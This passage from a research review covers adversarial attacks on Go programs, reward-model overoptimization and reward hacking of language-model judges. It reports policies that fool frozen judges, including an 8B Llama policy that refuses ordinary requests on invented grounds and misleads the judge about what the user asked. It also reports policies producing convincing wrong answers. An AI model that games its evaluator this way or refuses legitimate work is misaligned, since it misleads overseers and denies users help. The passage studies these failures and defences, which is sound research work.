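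Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program entirely on its own games. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still misjudged rings, even on an 11-by-11 board. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, a version of that adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits.

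The result shows that the weakness does not require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may discourage exploration. They did not test this by training a comparable program without self-play, and they say a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

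### Defence against a fixed attack is cheap

All three defended programs lost to new attackers, but Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding it. A few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games were enough to stop the original adversary. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders.

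The 18-to-1 ratio is compatible with the finding that one attacker needed less than 5% of the defended program's computation. The 5% figure compares a single attacker with everything that went into the defended program, while the ratio compares the computation needed to find new attacks with the computation needed to learn to stop them. Once a program exists, each repair takes much less computation than the attack that made it necessary.

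Both the attackers and the KataGo defenders usually lost when they were frozen and their opponent kept training. The side that had trained last won in most rounds, especially with little search. However, three of the nine attackers did poorly against the defender they were meant to beat. Tseng and colleagues think those attackers had got stuck, not that the defenders were unusually strong, because the final attacker beat all the defenders.

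The order of training also matters for overseers. If developers train a judge on examples that fooled it, they can probably fix those errors with little effort. But if they then freeze the judge and train a new policy against it, that training can find errors the fix missed. Testing the judge on the old examples would make it look more robust than it is, just as the original adversary's 0% win rate did for KataGo.

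Repeated repairs might eventually leave no useful attacks, depending on how many different attacks exist. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They see the computation needed to find attacks as the main obstacle, and suggest developing faster ways to find them. Wang and colleagues noted that after KataGo had practised on ring positions, the attacker needed more computation for each gain in win rate, so much more practice might make an attack require too much computation to be worthwhile.

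The other proposals change how the program learns. One is to train against a population of opponents, which Czempin and Gleave found could delay attackers in small games. Another is to let the defender keep updating while attackers search for an exploit, so it is no longer a fixed target.

### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has improved considerably since Tseng and colleagues' last tests. According to its website, KataGo released a larger type of network on 2 May 2024 and two strong networks, trained with support from the company ZhiziGo, in March and April 2026. One of the ZhiziGo networks has the highest reliable rating. The project also released transformer networks around the start of August 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new design makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

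These improvements are little evidence of resistance to attack. KataGo's ratings are calculated from games between its own networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to its website. The project mixes different networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them is an adversary trained to beat the others. We also can't assume that switching to transformers solved the problem with rings, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to the same kind of attack.

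A July 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's highest-ranked player, gives a sense of KataGo's strength. Shin had a two-stone head start in each of the three games. He lost the first and won the second by 4.5 points (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*), then won the third, and the match, by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin won narrowly with two extra stones, whereas Pelrine had beaten an older KataGo bot after giving it nine.

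In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because of the examples added by hand. The research problem remains unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of each. Some large rings in unusual combinations will still cause mistakes. An attacker trained against the current networks would probably find a way to win, but we can't tell from the experiments up to May 2024 how much computation that would now take.

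## Frozen reward models

A policy trained against a frozen reward model faces a target that never changes, as did the adversaries trained against a frozen KataGo. But developers want this training to produce good work, and for a while it usually does. Researchers can measure when the improvement stops by freezing reward models of many sizes and tracking the true score as training continues.

### From comparisons to a reward

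A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number r for a prompt and a response. To train it on people's preferences, they usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

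Once trained, the reward model can score millions of responses that nobody has read, so its score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use it. An unchanged policy generates n responses to each prompt, and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one.

### Atari agents and early text experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and normally kept supplying new comparisons as the agent improved. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained some reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely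 long rallies that repeated the same moves. The researchers attribute the poor results to changes in the agent's behaviour during training, which mean that a reward model built from early clips captures only part of the true reward.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested frozen reward models directly. They first trained agents and reward models together on nine games, using comparisons computed from the game's score. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

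New agents trained on a finished, frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained together with their reward models, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the score from the reward model rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The jointly trained agents sometimes went through similar episodes, but these were temporary because new comparisons penalized the exploit once the agent used it often.

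These reward models had already guided one agent to a good result, so they were accurate enough along that agent's path. A new agent explores differently and can reach situations the earlier comparisons did not cover. Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag agents failed in a similar way when they were paired with agents from another training run.

The early evidence from language models was less clear. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) compared two ways of collecting data for GPT-2. In the offline version, people judged only the original model's responses, and the reward model then stayed frozen. In the online version, people also judged responses from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

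The two versions did about equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. People preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table of human evaluations (its introduction gives 71% for Reddit). These figures compare single training runs, and results varied a lot between runs. For example, a policy trained with 60,000 human labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of the Reddit posts. The summary results therefore favour online data but are not conclusive.

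Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured how far a policy could usefully train against one frozen reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained several policies, allowing some to move further from the starting model than others, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

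### A gold model in place of human raters

Human comparisons are too expensive for measuring this decline precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they treated as the true score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each frozen proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

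They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y written by π.

Suppose training restricts a policy to a set of responses that together made up one in a thousand of its original outputs, without changing their relative frequencies. Each of these responses becomes 1,000 times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original policy is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

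One of the paper's examples shows how selection can go wrong, using a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores for a single prompt are erratic, and the best of 30,000 responses, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of responses grew.

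### Where the true score peaks

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that these formulas fit the average gold score, measured as a gain over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly further optimization erodes it. R peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning. The table gives the resulting peaks and their values for invented coefficients, with α = 0.8 for best-of-n, α = 0.5 for reinforcement learning and β = 0.2 for both.

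| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) = 2 | e^(α/β − 1) ≈ 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 20 nats |
| True score at the peak | α²/(4β) = 0.80 | β × e^(α/β − 1) ≈ 0.90 |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β = 4 | e^(α/β) ≈ 12.2 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 16 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, choosing from about 147 responses gives the highest true score, 0.80. Choosing from 1,000 lowers it to 0.76, and choosing from 60,000 lowers it to 0.53. In general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which the true score peaks, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times that distance.

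The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good, because Gao and colleagues chose it from experiments with n up to 1,000 and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be exactly right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse.

Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than the other method did for the same change in score, partly because some changes to a policy affect neither score. A limit of 10 nats is therefore strict for reinforcement learning and loose for the other method.

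Random errors in the reward model would not by themselves explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy then have true scores that are, on average, 1 point above average. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore still raises the true score, but only half as much as the proxy score.

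The true score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias of this kind. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the study's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same general explanation for current systems, and reports higher win rates when the reward model was lightly updated during training.

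### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues' results are the closest thing to a law for overseers of different fixed strengths. For both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, β fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the proxy's size. α also changed smoothly with size for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning a single value fit all the proxies.

Because α is constant, the formula predicts the same true score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, whatever the size of the reward model. A stronger reward model helps only later, by slowing the erosion. The effect can be large because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, cutting β by a tenth moves the peak for reinforcement learning from 20 nats to 35 and raises the peak score from 0.90 to 1.07. For best-of-n, the same cut moves the peak only from 4 nats to 4.9 and raises the score from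 0.80 to 0.89. The formulas still predict a peak as long as β is above zero, so a stronger frozen reward model delays the decline but does not prevent it.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

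Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the policy, which matters for the worry that a capable model will outgrow its overseer. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, so the larger policy was apparently no better at exploiting the reward model.

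This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison covers just two policies from the GPT-3 series, both far weaker than current models. Gao and colleagues did not expect either policy to be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for systems that can. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. It shared an architecture with the proxies, so it may have made some of the same mistakes, and a policy that exploited a shared mistake would have appeared to improve.

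### What a KL penalty changes

Developers commonly discourage a policy from moving too far by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r(y) − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still present the penalized reward as the standard objective. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the policy near responses that the reward model could judge and to preserve some variety in its writing. In their story tasks, it also kept the text coherent, since people judged only the style.

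The penalty does not rule out any particular exploit. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to a standard deviation of 1 and used λ = 0.1 for news summaries. Suppose one response in a million triggers an error that raises its score by 2, and all other responses score the same. With λ = 0.1, its probability relative to the others grows by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy produces it more than 99% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the factor is only 55, and the exploit stays rare. Training may never sample such a rare response, so part of the protection comes from limited search.

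In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. With a stronger penalty, training settled closer to the starting policy. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The KL penalty is a cruder safeguard than the restricted Nash response used in poker, which finds the safest policy for a given profit. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't distinguish safe changes from dangerous ones. Choosing λ well also requires knowing where the true score peaks.

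### Ensembles of reward models

Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a response has to fool most of them to score well. Christiano and colleagues already averaged the predictions of three networks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

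σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of a single model's, the same as averaging about 1.7 independent models. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5, because the shared part of the error remains.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the selected response's score can exceed its true quality. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected excess in best-of-n selection is at most √(2v log n), where v is the variance of the averaged error. For n = 1,000, this bound is 3.7σ with one reward model and 2.9σ with five that have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more models with that correlation cannot reduce it below 2.6σ.

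Some methods also lower a response's score when the reward models disagree about it. This catches errors that only one model makes. But when all the models overrate a response by the same amount, they agree, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone. Detecting it requires outside information, such as a human judgment or an answer key.

Experiments support this analysis. According to Afrin and Shihab's review, Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles often reduce overoptimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found that every member shares some failures. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before preference training than when they differed only in that stage. Czempin and Gleave's 80 laser tag opponents, which differed only in their starting weights, had a similar limitation. Ensembles of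 language models that judge responses directly may also share errors.

### Later tests of the formulas

Some newer methods train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize. The paper used win rate as judged by GPT-4 as the true score. The formula d(α − β log d) fit the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fit about equally well. The evidence that the true score rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

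Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the main gap in the earlier work, which is how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They prove that in a simplified model, where the true scores of responses follow a normal distribution, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If K is much smaller than log M, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused. If K is larger, the extra distance can't bring any further gain and risks overoptimization. Developers should therefore increase K in step with log M, which means that doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

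Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score each could achieve. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M.

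More data therefore helps very little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 1,000 would take a trillion comparisons.

The result covers the height of the peak, not the fall after it. The proof that the gain is achievable uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true score given the comparisons. The true score never falls, however hard a policy optimizes this proxy. In the experiments, the researchers located each peak using the gold scores, which developers don't have in practice. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and left tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

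## Language models as frozen judges

A reward model outputs only a score. A language model judge can also follow written criteria, check an answer step by step and explain its verdict, so it might be harder to exploit. Three studies from 2026 tested this by training policies against such judges. One treated a larger judge's score as the true score, and the other two used answer keys.

### Small judges that imitate a larger one

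Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization with a large reward model in place of human raters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of these scores.

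The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion parameters and first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for predicting the scores closely. Liu and colleagues froze each judge and trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against it for up to 1,200 steps.

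With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled Gao and colleagues'. Most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores peaked and then fell far. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

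Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges did not show this fall. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, invented grounds for refusing, and added text that presented the refusal as correct. The gold judge kept giving these outputs high scores, although its instructions included a warning about responses written to win a high score. Rewriting the instructions several times didn't help.

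A policy could have exploited Gao and colleagues' gold model in the same way. In this case the exploit was obvious to anyone who read the outputs, but readers could have mistaken a subtler one for real progress.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a judge model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, partly by misleading GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not score this high, so the result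 depended on the starting model as well as the judge.

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with the gold judge's on ordinary responses, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. This agreement did not predict what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
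| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rise |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rise |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one with almost the lowest agreement did not, at least by the gold judge's scores. Poker match results were similarly uninformative about how exploitable a player was. Agreement on ordinary responses shows little about how a judge will score the unusual ones that will come up in training.

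The judges that produced rising gold scores had all learned from the gold judge's reasoning. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that averaged 43 tokens instead of 982, the policies trained with it hacked it more severely. Liu and colleagues conclude that an effective judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. But a judge that imitates another's reasoning probably also inherits its mistakes, so a policy that learns to fool the copy will often fool the original. Because the gold judge was itself deceived, its rising scores can't show how much of the benefit was real. Human ratings of outputs from before the sudden rise would help determine that.

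### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

An answer key avoids the mistakes a gold judge can make. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training problem and judged them without seeing the key. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training algorithm, then made the model more likely to write the kind of answer it had accepted than the kind it had rejected.

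Zhou also switched off the model's usual long reasoning when it wrote answers. This held its accuracy near 20% on problems it can mostly solve with reasoning, and left many wrong answers for the judge to catch. After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

A short derivation shows where the difference comes from. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m its false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers it rejects. The judge passes a(1 − m) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f of them by mistake, so

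pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting the accuracy a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, the accuracy was 0.209 and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. After training, in the run with the smallest effect, it accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of right ones. With an accuracy of 0.202, the formula gives

before: 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

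after: 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716.

The final gap averaged 0.735 across all three runs. About 70% of that gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers. Training added the rest, almost entirely by raising the false-positive rate.

Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou scored the answers with a frozen copy of the original model. On a subset of 128 problems, this copy's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the answers had become more convincing to an unchanged judge. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, and they were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic.

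In a control run, Zhou replaced the judge's reward with a reward for matching the answer key. The gap then moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the inflation came from the judge's reward, not the training algorithm.

The policy does not always find the judge's errors during training. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The false-positive rate rose in the same three runs.

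Because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so an accurate policy leaves a judge little opportunity to make false positives. With its long reasoning switched on, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 84% of a related set of problems, and training produced a gap of only 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. The large gap in the main experiment therefore depended on an artificial handicap. Hard tasks can also leave room for a large gap, even without a handicap. On recent programming problems, a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched on solved 30%, and its pass rate under its own judgments was already 0.28 above its accuracy before any training.

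### Other judges and panels of judges

If the trained answers exploited one judge's quirks, other models should reject them. Zhou had several judges score wrong answers the policy gave before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (same model as the policy) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
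| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge became easier to fool, although only one of them, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was used in training. Llama's false-positive rate rose by only 9 percentage points, compared with 20 or more for the larger Qwen models. The adversary trained against KataGo also transferred unevenly to other Go programs.

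The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges accepted it, yet it accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, those rates would have been 24% and 47%, the products of their individual rates. Before training, the panel was weak mainly because its members tended to accept the same wrong answers. After training, it would have performed badly even if their errors had been independent, because two of the judges each accepted over 90% of wrong answers.

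Using the panel's verdict as the reward trained the policy to satisfy all three judges at once. The panel accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41%, while accuracy did not change. The false-positive rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Zhou proves that the same is true of a panel of these judges if an extra vote to accept never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection. Majority and unanimous voting both meet this condition. No panel that meets it can reliably reject wrong answers that look convincing to every member. Afrin and Shihab find a similar limit for averaged reward models, which they derive from the part of the error that all the models share.

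A panel can still be useful if its members use different evidence. For example, a judge that runs a program can reject code that looks right to judges that only read it. Zhou's model does not cover such a judge, because the judge's verdict depends on more than plausibility.

### Making the judge answer first

The 4-billion-parameter judge could solve 93% of the test problems when it reasoned about them without seeing an answer, but it accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. Even when it was told to solve each problem independently and reject when uncertain, its false-positive rate was 0.719.

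Zhou then required the judge, which could still see the proposed answer, to write down its own answer before comparing the two. The proposed answer passed only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012. A Llama judge had a rate of 0.035 under the same procedure. Hiding the proposed answer altogether also lowered the false-positive rate, to about 0.01 on the full test set, while the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

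The improvement makes sense because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate of about 7%. A rate of 0.719 is about ten times that limit, which Zhou takes as evidence that the proposed answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution. The new procedure also replaced the judge's score with an exact match between two answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from answering first and how much from the stricter rule.

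Zhou also used the hidden-answer procedure as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, either before or after training. The procedure stopped the judge from rewarding errors, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed within two rounds.

This remedy turns the judge into a second solver, so it works only on problems the judge can solve. Zhou's programming experiment shows the effect of this limit. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge chose the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. When the same small model was the judge, selecting from 16 programs instead of taking one widened the gap between approval and test results from 0.20 to 0.59.

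| Judge | Gap when it only scores programs | Gap when it first commits to its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

Committing to its own solution first helped the larger judge and slightly hurt the smaller one, whose solutions were mostly wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge that committed first did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, with a gap of 0.225.

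If a policy outgrew its judge, it would earn nothing for correctly solving a problem that the judge got wrong, because their answers would not match. It could earn the reward only by repeating the judge's mistake, so training would push it towards agreement with the judge, and its useful progress would stop near the judge's own ability. Comparing answers also requires a short final answer, such as a number. Two good essays on the same subject do not match, and Zhou leaves such tasks to future work.

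### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

Zhou's main experiments let a model judge its own answers, so the policy and the judge usually had the same underlying ability. Wang (2026) varied the policy's and the judge's abilities separately in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against separate frozen judges. Before training, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution and gave a one-word verdict on the final answer, without writing out any reasoning. The policy's reward was the judge's estimated probability that the answer was correct.

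To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang measured how much of the remaining room for false positives the policy had used up. A threshold set at the start, and then left alone, made each judge accept 80% of right answers. If f₀ is the judge's false-positive rate at that point and f is its rate later in training, then

fooled fraction = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

A fooled fraction of 0 means that the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 1 means that it accepts all of them. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% in steps 101 to 150. Dividing this rise of 59.5 percentage points by the 73.5% it originally rejected gives a fooled fraction of about 0.81 (0.82 from the unrounded figures).

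The table covers the seven judges that Wang paired with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Judge | AUC at start | False-positive rate at start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
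|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge was more resistant. But size alone did not reliably predict resistance, since the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even the most resistant judge ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers it saw.

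Most of the accepted errors looked like ordinary schoolwork mistakes. One solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. Among 220 wrong answers that a judge accepted, the first error was a wrong approach in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Training only had to make convincing wrong answers more common, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments it had produced unusual text aimed at the judge.

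None of the twelve pairs raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage of training. The judges may have given bad rewards, or the training may have been too short for these small models to learn much. To check, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so in its case the judges were at fault. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could have been chance, so its failure to improve under a judge is little evidence about the judges. Its fall from 33% to 9% or 2% under the weakest judges is much harder to explain by short training, because it still scored 32% at step 150 of training on the answer key.

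These falls also show a limit of Zhou's ceiling. Zhou used a policy's starting accuracy to predict how large the gap could become, which works only if training does not change accuracy. The smaller policy started at 33%, so this method would predict a maximum gap of 0.67. After the policy was trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge accepted practically all of the policy's held-out answers, but only 9% were right, a gap of about 0.91. A policy that gives fewer right answers can deceive the judge more often, as with the confident bluff in the introductory example.

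### Judge quality, the capability gap and independence

The studies suggest different reasons why a frozen judge fails. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, and a model of oversight based on Elo ratings also relates success to the difference in ability. On this view, developers could keep using the same judge until the policy approached or passed it. Wang finds more support for the idea that the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters most. Zhou argues that the deciding factor is whether the judge commits to an answer independently of the one it sees.

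Wang tested the capability-gap view on judge-policy pairs chosen in advance, with the judge's advantage over the policy larger in one pair than in the other. If that advantage protects the judge, the policy should take longer to fool it in the pair with the larger gap.

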